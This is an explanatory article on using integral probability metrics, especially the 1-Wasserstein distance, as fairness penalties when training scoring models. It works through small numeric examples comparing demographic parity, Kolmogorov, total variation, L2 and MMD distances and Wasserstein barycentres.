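# Integral probability metrics and the 1-Wasserstein distance as fairness penalties in neural network training

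## Scores, groups and the penalty added to the training loss

Banks, hospitals, courts and employers use statistical models that give each person a score, such as the estimated chance that an applicant will repay a loan or that a patient has a disease. Developers train the models on past records, and the scores often differ between men and women or between people of different races. One remedy is a fairness penalty, an extra term that a developer adds to the training loss (the quantity that training minimizes). The penalty grows as the groups' scores become more different.

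The penalty requires a measure of how much two groups' scores differ. Integral probability metrics are a family of such measures. Each is the largest difference between the two groups' averages of a function, over a chosen set of functions. The 1-Wasserstein distance belongs to this family and is the smallest average distance that one group's scores must move to match the other group's distribution. Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, added this distance to the training loss of a logistic regression, a simple one-layer classifier.

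### From a score to a decision

A score is the number a model outputs for a person before any decision, usually between 0 and 1. A threshold turns scores into decisions, with a yes for everyone whose score is above it and a no for everyone else. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the standard justification for using a threshold, which applies when the score is the true probability of the good outcome. Suppose a wrong yes costs c and a wrong no costs d. For a person with score s, a yes costs (1 − s)c on average and a no costs sd, so a yes has the lower average cost exactly when s > c/(c + d). If the two costs are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If bad loans become more costly, so that a wrong yes costs 13 for every 7 that a wrong no costs, the threshold rises to 0.65.

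Thresholds change, often long after training has ended. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) mentions colleges, where the numbers of places and applicants change from year to year, and doctors who adjust the diagnostic cut-off based on a patient's family history.

Now take two groups of four people with these scores:

- Group A: 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8
- Group B: 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9

Both groups have an average score of 0.5. A bank with a threshold of 0.5 approves half of each group, but with a threshold of 0.65 it approves one person in A and two in B.

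| Threshold | Yes rate, group A | Yes rate, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.35 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.65 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.85 | 0% | 25% |

For scores between 0 and 1, a group's mean equals its yes rate averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, so the difference in means is the average of the signed gaps in yes rates. The means are equal here because group A's yes rate is 25 points higher over two stretches of low thresholds and group B's is 25 points higher over two equally long stretches of high ones, so the gaps cancel. Han and colleagues prove that the gap in means can never exceed the average absolute gap in yes rates across thresholds. It can be far smaller, as in this example.

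### The fairness criteria

A group is the set of people who share a value of a sensitive attribute such as sex, race or age band. Demographic parity (or statistical parity) holds when every group has the same rate of yes decisions at the threshold in use. The eight scores above satisfy it at a threshold of 0.5 but violate it at 0.65. Jiang and colleagues define strong demographic parity, which removes this dependence on the threshold by requiring every group to have the same distribution of scores. Parity then holds at every threshold. *A Canonical Data Transformation for Achieving Inter- and Within-group Fairness* (2023) calls the same idea threshold-invariant fairness.

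Either of two functions can make "the same distribution" precise. The cumulative distribution function (CDF) of a group gives, for each value t, the share of the group scoring t or less. At t = 0.65 it is 0.75 for group A and 0.5 for group B. The yes rate is one minus the CDF at the threshold. The quantile function is the inverse of the CDF and gives, for each share u, the score at or below which that share of the group falls. At u = 0.75 it is 0.6 for group A and 0.7 for group B. Strong demographic parity means that the two groups have the same CDF, or equivalently the same quantile function.

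Parity does not depend on whether the people who got a yes deserved it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposes criteria that use the label Y, the outcome the model is trained to predict, where Y = 1 is the good outcome, such as a repaid loan. Equal opportunity holds when people with label 1 have the same yes rate in every group. Equalized odds also requires this for people with label 0. The paper extends equalized odds to scores as well. If a score is independent of the group among people with the same label, every threshold on that score satisfies equalized odds.

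All of these compare the same kind of thing on different people. Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn (2022), in *Metrizing Fairness*, write them as one condition, here with S for the score, G for the group and C for the people who enter the comparison:

$$\big|\,P(S \le t \mid G=A,\, C) - P(S \le t \mid G=B,\, C)\,\big| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } t$$

When ε = 0, this condition is strong demographic parity if C is everybody, and equal opportunity at every threshold if C is the people with label 1. Applying it to both label 1 and label 0 gives equalized odds.

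| Criterion | Who enters the comparison | What must match |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | everyone | yes rate at the threshold in use |
| Strong demographic parity | everyone | the whole score distribution |
| Equal opportunity | people with label 1 | yes rate at the threshold in use |
| Equalized odds | label 1 against label 1, label 0 against label 0 | yes rates at the threshold in use |

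Any program that computes a distance between two lists of scores can therefore be used for any of the criteria, provided the lists are filtered first. The filter can change the result. Suppose, for this paragraph only, that the people who would repay are those scoring 0.6 and 0.8 in group A and those scoring 0.3 and 0.9 in group B. At threshold 0.5 demographic parity still holds, but everyone who would repay in A gets a loan, while only half of those in B do.

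A model usually cannot satisfy both parity (equal yes rates across groups) and equalized odds. If equalized odds holds, the gap in yes rates between the groups equals the gap in their shares of label 1 multiplied by the difference between the true positive rate (yes decisions among people with label 1) and the false positive rate (yes decisions among people with label 0). With label-1 shares of 60% and 40% and rates of 80% and 20%, the yes rates differ by 12 percentage points. In *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning*, del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2020) state the general result that a model can satisfy parity or equalized odds but not both when the label depends on the group and the prediction depends on the label. Whether parity is the right aim in a given case is contested.

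### The penalised objective

Deleting the sensitive attribute from the data does little to reduce the gap between groups in a classifier's predictions. *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier test on census records in which about 30% of men and 11% of women belonged to the high-income class, a gap of 0.19. A standard classifier widened the gap to about 0.34 in its predictions. With sex removed from the inputs, the gap was still 0.28, because other columns carried much of the same information.

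A penalty acts on the scores themselves. Write ℓ for the prediction loss on one person, s for that person's score, y for the label, and P_A and P_B for the two groups' score distributions. Training then looks for the network parameters θ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(s_i, y_i) \;+\; \lambda\, D(P_A, P_B)$$

The first term is the average prediction loss over N people. D is a distance between the score distributions P_A and P_B, and the weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much that distance counts. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training. As λ grows, the solutions that minimize the total loss have more similar distributions. When λ is very large, the network can give everyone the same score, which makes D zero and the scores useless. For equal opportunity, P_A and P_B are the score distributions of only the people with label 1 in each group. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (Liu, Chen and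 colleagues, 2025) sets out the objective in this general form and treats the choice of D as the open question.

Each training step uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each of the network's parameters increased slightly, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Using every record for each step would be slow, so developers draw a new minibatch each time, a small random sample of perhaps a few hundred people. The penalty is also computed from the minibatch's scores, so it can depend on only a few people. About a third of the people in those census records were women. A minibatch of 256 would include about 85 women, of whom only about nine would have a high income, so an equal-opportunity penalty would use only about nine women's scores.

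Developers can also intervene before training, by changing labels in the records or transforming the features until they carry little information about the group. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, object that such repairs treat the learning algorithm as a black box, which makes the loss of accuracy hard to predict. After training, developers can adjust the network's outputs. Hardt and colleagues do this with separate thresholds for each group, randomised where necessary. Their method requires each person's group when the decision is made, and Zafar and colleagues point out that using it then amounts to disparate treatment, one of the two forms of discrimination in US law. A penalty requires group membership only during training, as long as the group is not one of the network's inputs.

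A penalty does not guarantee fairness. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar, 2026) makes this criticism of soft penalties in general. Training settles where the two parts of the objective balance, and if the remaining gap is too wide, the developer has to raise λ and train again.

### Penalties on means and covariances

Demographic parity concerns the yes rate, which is hard to train on. A tiny change in a parameter usually moves nobody's score across the threshold, so the yes rate doesn't change and its gradient is zero. Average scores change smoothly, and the early methods used them.

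Kamishima and colleagues based their penalty on mutual information, which measures how much knowing a person's group reveals about the decision. To reduce computation, they estimated each group's probability of a yes by its average score. The penalty adds up terms of the form ln(group's average / overall average) for both the yes and no probabilities, so it is zero whenever the group averages are equal, as in the eight scores above. Calders, Karim and colleagues (2013) constrained the groups' mean outcomes or mean errors in linear regression.

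Zafar and colleagues wanted to enforce the 80% rule, a US rule of thumb by which one group's yes rate should be at least 80% of the other's. (In the running example the ratio is 50% at threshold 0.65.) The rule is not a convex function of the parameters, so an optimiser has no assurance of finding the best solution. They substituted the covariance between group membership z, coded 0 or 1, and the signed distance d from a person's features to the decision boundary, which is convex for the classifiers they studied. With two groups, and p the share of people with z = 1, a line of algebra gives

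$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (z_i - \bar z)\, d_i \;=\; p(1-p)\,\big(\bar d_{1} - \bar d_{0}\big)$$

Bounding the covariance therefore bounds the difference between the two groups' means of d, rather than of the score. They used this bound as a constraint and noted that it can be rewritten as a penalty. The covariance is also zero on the running example. In logistic regression, the log-odds of the score, ln(s/(1 − s)), take the place of d, and they sum to zero in each group because they cancel in pairs, such as those of 0.2 and 0.8.

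Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) examined such constraints in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*. Adding the same constant to every output leaves the covariance unchanged but works like a change of threshold, and in the example the move from 0.5 to 0.65 breaks parity. On 1,000 census records, they found that tightening the covariance constraint on a lightly regularised classifier had no effect on the gap in yes rates. Their explanation is that a flexible model can satisfy the constraint by shifting its outputs for a few selected people, which changes hardly any decisions. Han and colleagues give a similar toy case. One group has four scores of 0.4 and one of 0.9, the other has six scores of 0.5, and both average 0.5. At a threshold of 0.45, the yes rates are 20% and 100%.

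Mean penalties are still common. Liu and colleagues call the absolute gap in means the most used choice of D. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) uses it as a comparison method, computed on each minibatch from the average predicted probability that a pixel belongs to the object. Troxell and colleagues replace the penalty with a final network layer that moves each batch of outputs to the nearest batch meeting the constraint. This guarantees that the constraint holds on each batch, but their constraint is also on averages. They argue that averages are a tractable stand-in for parity in classification and often the exact target in regression. With an equal-means constraint, their layer would not change the eight scores.

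Han and colleagues tested the mean penalty on a small neural network trained on US census data about employment. The penalty made the average scores of men and women almost the same. Their score distributions still differed visibly, so the gap in yes rates continued to depend on the threshold.

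## Integral probability metrics: comparing groups through test functions

A penalty on average scores compares two groups through a single function of the score, the score itself. Another function, such as the square, can show a difference that the mean misses. In the running example, the groups have equal mean scores, but the mean squared score is 0.30 for group A and 0.35 for group B. An integral probability metric (IPM) is the largest gap between the two groups' averages over a set of functions.

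### The definition

Statisticians call each function f in the set a test function, and the set itself, written $\mathcal F$, the generator. With S for the score, the IPM between the two groups' score distributions is

$$D_{\mathcal F}(P_A, P_B) \;=\; \sup_{f \in \mathcal F}\; \big|\, \mathbb E_A f(S) - \mathbb E_B f(S) \,\big|$$

where E_A and E_B are averages over the groups and "sup" means the largest value, or the limit that the values approach if no single function attains it. Müller (1997), in *Integral Probability Metrics and Their Generating Classes of Functions*, gave the family this name, replacing the older "metrics with a ζ-structure". Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, noted that such metrics had mostly served as theoretical tools, and worked out how to estimate several of them from samples.

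The demographic parity gap at a fixed threshold is an IPM whose generator contains one function, a step that equals 1 for scores above the threshold and 0 otherwise. The average of this function over a group's scores is the group's yes rate, so the IPM is the gap in yes rates. The mean penalty also has a generator with one function, f(s) = s.

An IPM is a pseudo-metric for any generator. It is never negative, it is the same in both directions, and it is zero between identical distributions. It also obeys the triangle inequality because, for any third distribution Q and any f in the generator, the gap in averages between A and B is at most the gap between A and Q plus the gap between Q and B, and neither of those gaps can exceed the corresponding IPM. A true metric must also be zero *only* between identical distributions, so for any two different distributions the generator must contain at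 least one function whose averages differ. The set of all steps meets this condition because the yes rates at every threshold determine the whole distribution, but a single step does not, as the running example shows at a threshold of 0.5.

Some familiar distances have no generator. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0, and group B is the same except that a share α of its members score 1. For any f, the two averages differ by α·|f(1) − f(0)|, so every IPM grows in proportion to α. Müller uses this argument to rule out two older metrics, those of Lévy and Prohorov. It also rules out the 2-Wasserstein distance, which squares each movement of a score before averaging and then takes the square root, because that distance equals √α here.

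### Five generators

The effect of a generator is easiest to see from the slopes of its functions. For scores between 0 and 1, with F_A and F_B for the groups' CDFs and f′ for the slope of f, integration by parts gives

$$\mathbb E_A f(S) - \mathbb E_B f(S) \;=\; \int_0^1 f'(t)\,\big[F_B(t) - F_A(t)\big]\,dt$$

Each stretch of scores contributes to the gap in averages the slope of f there times the gap between the CDFs. Without a limit on f, multiplying it by a large number could make the gap in averages as large as we like. Most of the generators below amount to different limits on the slope of f.

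**Step functions.** If the generator contains a step function at every threshold, the IPM is the largest gap between the two CDFs, known as the Kolmogorov distance. In the running example it is 0.25. The fairness condition of Rychener and colleagues, a gap of at most ε at every t, is equivalent to a Kolmogorov distance of at most ε.

**Bounded functions.** The generator of the total variation distance contains every function with values between 0 and 1, however jagged. The best choice of f is 1 wherever group A's scores are more common than group B's and 0 elsewhere. In the running example, the groups have no scores in common, so f can be 1 on all of A's scores and 0 on all of B's, and the distance is 1, its maximum. The same happens with any two finite lists that have no value in common, so analysts usually smooth the scores into density curves first, as *Retiring ΔDP* does.

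Total variation has a maximum of 1 when the test functions range from 0 to 1. When they range from −1 to 1, every value doubles and the maximum is 2. Values here follow the first convention. Müller uses the doubled version, as do Sriperumbudur and colleagues and Han and colleagues, whose "area between density curves" runs from 0 to 2. Rychener and colleagues define the version with a maximum of 1 but list the generator of the doubled one. A developer who switches conventions must halve or double λ to keep the same penalty.

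Total variation is also an f-divergence, a family that compares distributions through the ratio of their densities and includes the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that total variation is the only non-trivial distance that is both an integral probability metric and an f-divergence.

**Functions of slope at most 1.** Limiting the slope of f to between −1 and 1 gives the 1-Wasserstein distance (W1), the least average movement that makes the groups' scores match. The integral above is largest when f rises at slope 1 wherever B's CDF is higher and falls at slope 1 wherever A's is higher. In the running example, B's CDF is higher only below 0.5 and A's only above it, so min(s, 1 − s) attains the maximum. This function averages 0.3 over group A and 0.2 over group B, so W1 is the difference, 0.1.

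**Functions with a limited total of squared slope.** This generator contains the functions f for which the integral of f′² is at most 1. Such a function can be steep over a short stretch if it is flat elsewhere. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the IPM is the L2 distance between the CDFs, which is the square root of the integral of their squared difference. In the running example, the CDFs differ by 0.25 over four stretches of length 0.1, so the squared distance is 4 × 0.1 × 0.0625 = 0.025 and the distance is about 0.158. The energy distance is twice the squared distance, or 0.05.

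The squared versions are convenient for training but are not IPMs, since they can violate the triangle inequality. For example, if one distribution has everyone at 0, another has everyone at 1, and a third is split evenly between 0 and 1, the squared L2 distance from each of the first two to the third is 0.25. The squared distance between the first two is 1, which is more than the sum of those two distances, 0.5.

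**The unit ball of a kernel space.** A kernel k(s, s′) is a function that measures how similar two scores are. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−(s − s′)²/2σ²), equals 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and the bandwidth σ controls how quickly. Sums of multiples of these bell curves make up a space of functions in which every function has a size, called its norm. The generator of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the set of functions in that space with norm at most 1. Nobody has to search for the best one, because the answer has a closed form:

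$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb E\,k(a,a') + \mathbb E\,k(b,b') - 2\,\mathbb E\,k(a,b)$$

with a and a′ drawn independently from group A, and b and b′ from group B. The result depends heavily on the kernel. For the eight scores a Gaussian kernel gives 0.35 with σ = 0.1 but only 0.04 with σ = 1. The kernel min(s, s′) gives 0.158, exactly the L2 distance between the CDFs. With the kernel s·s′ the MMD shrinks to the gap in means, which is 0 here, so the MMD is a true metric only for suitable kernels.

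| Distance | Test functions in the generator | Value for the eight scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in means | f(s) = s only | 0 |
| Parity gap at threshold 0.65 | one step, at 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Kolmogorov | a step at any threshold | 0.25 |
| Total variation | any function with values from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| W1 | slope between −1 and 1 | 0.1 |
| L2 distance between CDFs | squared slope integrating to at most 1 | 0.158 |
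| Squared L2 distance | not an IPM | 0.025 |
| Energy distance | not an IPM, though its square root is | 0.05 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel, σ = 0.1 | unit ball of the kernel's space | 0.35 |

For scores between 0 and 1, W1 is never larger than the L2 distance, which is never larger than the Kolmogorov distance. These distances are the average, root-mean-square and largest gaps between the two groups' cumulative distribution functions, and an average cannot exceed a root mean square, which cannot exceed a maximum. Total variation is at least as large as the Kolmogorov distance, since step functions are among the functions with values from 0 to 1. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ReLU integral probability metric and its applications* that a larger generator can pick up more complex differences between groups, but gives noisier estimates and makes the metric harder to compute.

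### Guessers, utilities and decision rules

Sriperumbudur and colleagues interpret a test function as a classifier that guesses a person's group from the score. They prove that an IPM measures how well the best such classifier can do when its rule must come from the generator. With two groups of equal size and a generator of steps, the best accuracy is (1 + D)/2. In the running example, the best classifier that uses a single cut-off guesses A for scores up to 0.65 and B above it, and is right 62.5% of the time. A classifier that can use the whole generator of total variation is always right, because it can assign each score to the group it belongs to.

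Rychener and colleagues interpret the test functions as utility functions, which give the benefit a person gets from each score. They imagine someone judging a model before birth, without knowing their own features, group or preferences. That person would call the model ε-fair if, for every utility function in the generator, the expected benefit differed by at most ε between the groups. This condition holds exactly when the IPM is at most ε. They conclude that there is no objective conceptual reason to prefer the Kolmogorov distance, which underlies the usual definition of parity, to any other IPM.

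That conclusion depends on which utilities the generator includes. A loan applicant is presumably never worse off with a higher score, so a plausible utility for loans never decreases as the score rises.

The Kolmogorov distance does well on this test. A step function is the utility of an applicant who cares only about whether their score passes some threshold. Müller also identified all the functions that can be added to the steps without changing the distance. They are the functions whose total variation, the sum of their rises and falls, is at most 1, and they include every increasing utility that runs from 0 to 1. So if the Kolmogorov distance is 0.25, belonging to one group instead of the other changes the expected value of any such utility by at most 0.25.

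Total variation does badly in the running example, where its value of 1 comes from a utility that assigns full benefit to scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and none to 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. Nobody values credit scores this way. Such preferences make more sense when the outcomes are unordered categories, such as which of several advertisements a person sees.

The W1 generator excludes the all-or-nothing applicant, because a step has infinite slope. It suits cases where the score sets something gradual, such as an interest rate or a salary. But it also allows utilities that fall as the score rises, and these can determine the result. The function min(s, 1 − s), which produced the value of 0.1, is the utility of someone who most wants a score of 0.5. A borrower might want that if a sympathetic loan officer reviewed only borderline cases, but this is far-fetched. If utilities cannot fall as the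 score rises, the largest gap is 0.05. A utility that rises up to a score of 0.5 and is then flat gives this gap in favour of group A, and one that is flat up to 0.5 and then rises gives the same gap in favour of group B.

*Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2020) uses the favourable direction of the score to split W1 into the movement that favours one group and the movement that favours the other. In the running example, each part is 0.05. The larger part is always the biggest gap that an increasing utility of slope at most 1 can produce. When one group is ahead at every threshold, the smaller part is zero and the objection to W1's odd utilities no longer applies.

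The L2 generator lies between these cases. Under it, a utility can rise by at most 0.1 over a band of scores 0.01 wide, compared with 0.01 under W1 and 1 under the Kolmogorov distance. The L2 generator also includes utilities that fall as the score rises. For the MMD with a Gaussian kernel, the natural test functions are bell curves centred on particular scores. With σ = 0.1, the one that determines the result in the running example peaks at 0.5. The utility reading alone therefore gives some reason to prefer the Kolmogorov distance for yes-or-no decisions. Rychener and colleagues argue for other metrics mainly on computational grounds.

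*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) introduced total variation and W1 to the fairness literature. One of its examples is an advertising network that sorted website visitors into 66 market segments, which a bank used to decide which credit card to show them. The paper measures departures from parity by the total variation distance between the groups' outcome distributions. If that distance is at most ε, the groups' probabilities differ by at most ε for every set of outcomes. With two outcomes, yes and no, total variation is the gap in yes rates, as *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) notes.

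Dwork and colleagues' main proposal, however, concerned individuals. Given a measure of how different two people are for the task at hand, their chances of a yes should differ by no more than that amount. This does not by itself produce parity between groups. Dwork and colleagues showed that the largest gap in yes rates it allows is the earthmover distance between the groups, another name for W1, provided that no two people are more than 1 apart. This follows from the definition of an IPM, because the chance of a yes is a function of the person with slope at most 1, which makes the decision rule itself a test function. The distances here are between people, not scores. If the measure places two groups far apart, treating similar people similarly can leave a wide gap in yes rates.

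### Agreement on perfect parity, disagreement on everything else

The Kolmogorov distance, total variation, W1, the L2 distance and the MMD with a suitable kernel are all true metrics. Each is zero exactly when the two groups have the same score distribution, which is when the model satisfies strong demographic parity. If two models both violate parity, the choice of metric can change which one is closer to it.

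Consider two models that each score four people per group.

- Model M gives group A the scores 0.30, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.60, and group B 0.32, 0.32, 0.62 and 0.62.
- Model N gives group A the scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and group B 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6.

| Distance | Model M | Model N | Closer to parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov | 0.50 | 0.25 | N |
| Total variation | 1 | 0.25 | N |
| W1 | 0.02 | 0.15 | M |
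| L2 distance between CDFs | 0.10 | 0.19 | M |

Under M, the groups' yes rates are equal at almost every threshold, but at thresholds between 0.60 and 0.62, half of group B gets a yes and nobody in group A does. Under N, group A's yes rate is 25 points higher at every threshold from 0.2 to 0.8. A lender whose threshold could end up anywhere has reason to prefer M, but one who knows the threshold will be 0.61 should prefer N. A lender who can't rule out 0.61 may also prefer N, because its largest gap between the groups is smaller.

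Han and colleagues found reversals of this kind in trained networks. On four datasets, they compared a penalty on the gap in means with adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict the group from the score and the first is trained to prevent this. Adversarial training had the lower W1 in all eight comparisons, but the lower area between density curves (twice the total variation) in only six. In one reversal, for race in a census income dataset, the mean penalty gave an area of 0.102 and a W1 of 0.0083, while adversarial training gave 0.111 and 0.0034. This reversal is weak evidence, though, because the area for adversarial training had a standard deviation of 0.09 over ten runs, about ten times the difference in area between the methods.

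Part of the disagreement comes from the units of the score. If a developer halves every score and every threshold, all decisions stay the same, and so do the Kolmogorov distance and total variation, but W1 halves. More generally, any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the Kolmogorov distance and total variation unchanged but can change W1. Han and colleagues list invariance to such transformations among the properties that a fairness measure should have. *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (2025) recommends invariant measures when the concern is bias in how the model ranks people.

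W1 itself can be made invariant. *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2023) replaces each score with the share of all people, both groups together, who score that much or less, and then computes W1 on those shares. This gives 0.25 for M and 0.16 for N, so N becomes the model closer to parity. The shift of only 0.02 in M's scores moves group B past a quarter of the population each time. That quarter matters to a lender who uses the score only to rank applicants. If a lender sets interest rates directly from the score, a difference of 0.02 is small, and ordinary W1 describes it better.

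## What the 1-Wasserstein distance between two groups' scores measures

W1, the least average movement that makes two groups' scores match, has four equivalent expressions when the scores lie on a line.

### Four expressions for W1

With Q_A and Q_B for the groups' quantile functions,

$$W_1(P_A,P_B)\;=\;\min_{\pi}\,\mathbb E_{\pi}|a-b|\;=\;\int_0^1\!|F_A(t)-F_B(t)|\,dt\;=\;\int_0^1\!|Q_A(u)-Q_B(u)|\,du\;=\;\max_{|f'|\le 1}\,\big[\mathbb E_A f(S)-\mathbb E_B f(S)\big]$$

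In the first expression, π is a transport plan, which matches members of group A with members of group B so that everyone has a partner. In the running example, the plan with the smallest average distance between partners' scores matches the groups in sorted order: 0.2 with 0.1, 0.4 with 0.3, 0.6 with 0.7 and 0.8 with 0.9. The scores in each pair differ by 0.1, so W1 is 0.1.

*A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) proves that matching scores in sorted order minimizes the average distance moved. The proof uses the fact that the distance between two scores is the length of the interval of thresholds between them. At a threshold of 0.35, for example, 25% of group A and 50% of group B score at or below it, so any plan must move at least 25% of group A down across 0.35. The same reasoning applies at every threshold, so the average distance under any plan is at least the area between the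 two CDFs. Sorted order achieves this minimum because everyone who crosses a given threshold crosses it in the same direction. A plan that sends 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.1 makes two people cross the thresholds between 0.2 and 0.3 in opposite directions, which raises the average distance to 0.15.

In the running example the area is 4 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.1. The quantile expression comes from matching people in sorted order, which pairs the person at share u of group A with the person at share u of group B. Jiang and colleagues illustrate the equality by drawing the region between two CDF curves. Vertical slices of the region measure gaps in CDFs and horizontal slices measure gaps in quantiles, and both add up to the same area. According to *Wasserstein distance in terms of the Comonotonicity Copula* (2023), Giorgio dall'Aglio proved the result for the line without mentioning Wasserstein distances.

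The groups can differ in size. If group A had two people, at 0.4 and 0.8, and group B had four, at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, each person in A would stand for half of group A. The plan would split the half at 0.4 between 0.3 and 0.5, and the half at 0.8 between 0.7 and 0.9. W1 would again be 0.1.

The last expression is the IPM with test functions of slope at most 1, and the Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem states that it equals the transport cost. If f has slope at most 1, then f(a) − f(b) is at most |a − b| for every pair of partners in a plan, so the gap between the groups' averages of f cannot exceed the plan's cost, which proves one half of the theorem. If a plan and a function give the same value, both are therefore optimal. In the running example, the function min(s, 1 − s) falls by exactly 0.1 from each person in A to their partner in B. The plan moves each person the same distance, so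 both the function and the plan are optimal. The CDFs are equal between 0.4 and 0.6, so a function that stays flat at 0.4 over that interval is also optimal.

The plan with the smallest average movement is not always unique. If group A scores 0.2 and 0.4 and group B scores 0.4 and 0.6, both people in A can move up by 0.2, or one can stay at 0.4 while the other moves from 0.2 to 0.6. The average movement is 0.2 either way. W1 does not distinguish between moving many people a little and moving a few people a lot if the average movement is the same. Hu, Ratz and Charpentier (2023), in *Parametric Fairness with Statistical Guarantees*, note that the optimal map is unique only when the distance raises movements to a power above 1, as the 2-Wasserstein distance (W2) does.

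### The average yes-rate gap

For scores between 0 and 1, Jiang and colleagues prove that W1 equals two quantities that a lender might care about. The first is the gap between the groups' approval rates, averaged over a threshold drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The second is the expected share of group A's decisions that change at such a threshold when A's scores are moved onto B's distribution with the smallest possible average change in score.

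The gap in yes rates at a threshold is the gap between the CDFs at that threshold, so its average over uniform thresholds is the area between the CDFs, which is W1. For the other quantity, consider one person whose score moves from x to x′. The decision on this person changes only if the threshold falls between x and x′, which happens with probability |x − x′|. The average of these probabilities over the group is the average movement, which is also W1.

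In the running example, the yes rates differ by 25 points at 40% of thresholds and agree at the other 60%, so the average gap is 10 points. Moving a score from 0.2 to 0.1 changes the decision at 10% of thresholds, as does each of the other three moves, so on average 10% of decisions change. Matching scores in sorted order minimizes the number of changed decisions at every threshold, not only on average. At a threshold of 0.65, the yes rates are 25% and 50%, so any repair that gives group A group B's score distribution must change at least one of A's four decisions. The sorted plan changes only one, by moving 0.6 to 0.7.

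*Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* extends the theorem to error rates. In the earlier example, the borrowers who would repay have scores of 0.6 and 0.8 in group A and 0.3 and 0.9 in group B. W1 between these scores is (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2, so the groups' true positive rates differ by 20 percentage points on average. If scores don't run from 0 to 1, dividing W1 by the length of the score range gives the average difference.

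The uniform threshold is often a poor assumption. Most lenders have reason to use a threshold above 0.5, yet half of the thresholds in the average lie below 0.5. In the running example, the average gap is about 17 points if the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.6 and 0.9, and the gap is zero for any threshold between 0.4 and 0.6.

The theorem also implies that W1 equals the gap in mean scores if one group has the higher yes rate at every threshold. A penalty on W1 then has the same value as a penalty on the gap in means. The two penalties differ only when the CDFs cross, as they do in the running example.

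### More than two groups

With several groups, a developer can measure how far each group is from a common target. Jiang and colleagues choose the target that requires the fewest changed decisions. If group g makes up a share p_g of the population, moving every group to a distribution Q changes an expected share of decisions equal to

$$\sum_g p_g\, W_1(P_g, Q)$$

The Q that minimises this sum is the W1 barycentre, the distribution closest on average to all the groups. By the quantile expression for W1, its quantile at each share u is a weighted median of the groups' quantiles, because that is the value q that minimises the weighted average of |Q_g(u) − q| over the groups. The quantiles of the W2 barycentre are weighted means instead, because W2 squares the distances.

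Add a third group C of the same size to the running example, with scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6.

| Rank within group | A | B | C | W1 barycentre (median) | W2 barycentre (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.167 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.333 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.600 |
| Highest | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.767 |

The distances to the W1 barycentre are 0.025 for A and 0.075 for each of B and C. Moving all three groups there would change about 6% of decisions at a random threshold. (The loss of accuracy from such a move is a separate matter.)

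When there are only two groups and one is larger, the weighted median of their quantiles is always the larger group's quantile. The repair that changes the fewest decisions therefore leaves the larger group's scores unchanged and moves the smaller group's scores to match the larger group's distribution. If the groups are the same size, all target distributions whose quantiles lie between theirs change equally few decisions.

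This matters when the average score has to stay fixed. Charpentier, Hu and Ratz (2023), in *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters*, study motor insurance, where premiums must match claims on average. In their data the chance of a claim is 8.94% for men, 8.20% for women and 8.67% overall. About 64% of the policyholders are therefore men, so the W1 barycentre would give women the men's distribution. Premiums would then reflect an average risk of 8.94%, about 3% too high. The W2 barycentre, which the paper uses, keeps the average at 8.67%.

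One can also compare the groups with one another instead of with a target. Jiang and colleagues report the sum of W1 over all pairs of groups, which is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.35 in the three-group example. They also show that the groups' distances to the barycentre bound this sum from above. By the triangle inequality, the distance between two groups is at most the sum of their distances to any common target. Each of K groups belongs to K − 1 pairs, so the pairwise sum is at most K − 1 times the sum of the distances to the target. In the example this bound is 2 × 0.175 = 0.35, which equals the pairwise sum. A penalty based on a target also needs fewer distances, 8 instead of 28 for eight groups.

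A sum over pairs grows with the number of groups, so it is a poor basis for comparing datasets. These are Jiang and colleagues' figures for a logistic regression trained without any fairness penalty, with the sum divided by the number of pairs in the last column:

| Dataset | Groups | Summed pairwise gap | Average per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 4 | 0.806 | 0.134 |
| Bank marketing | 5 | 0.610 | 0.061 |
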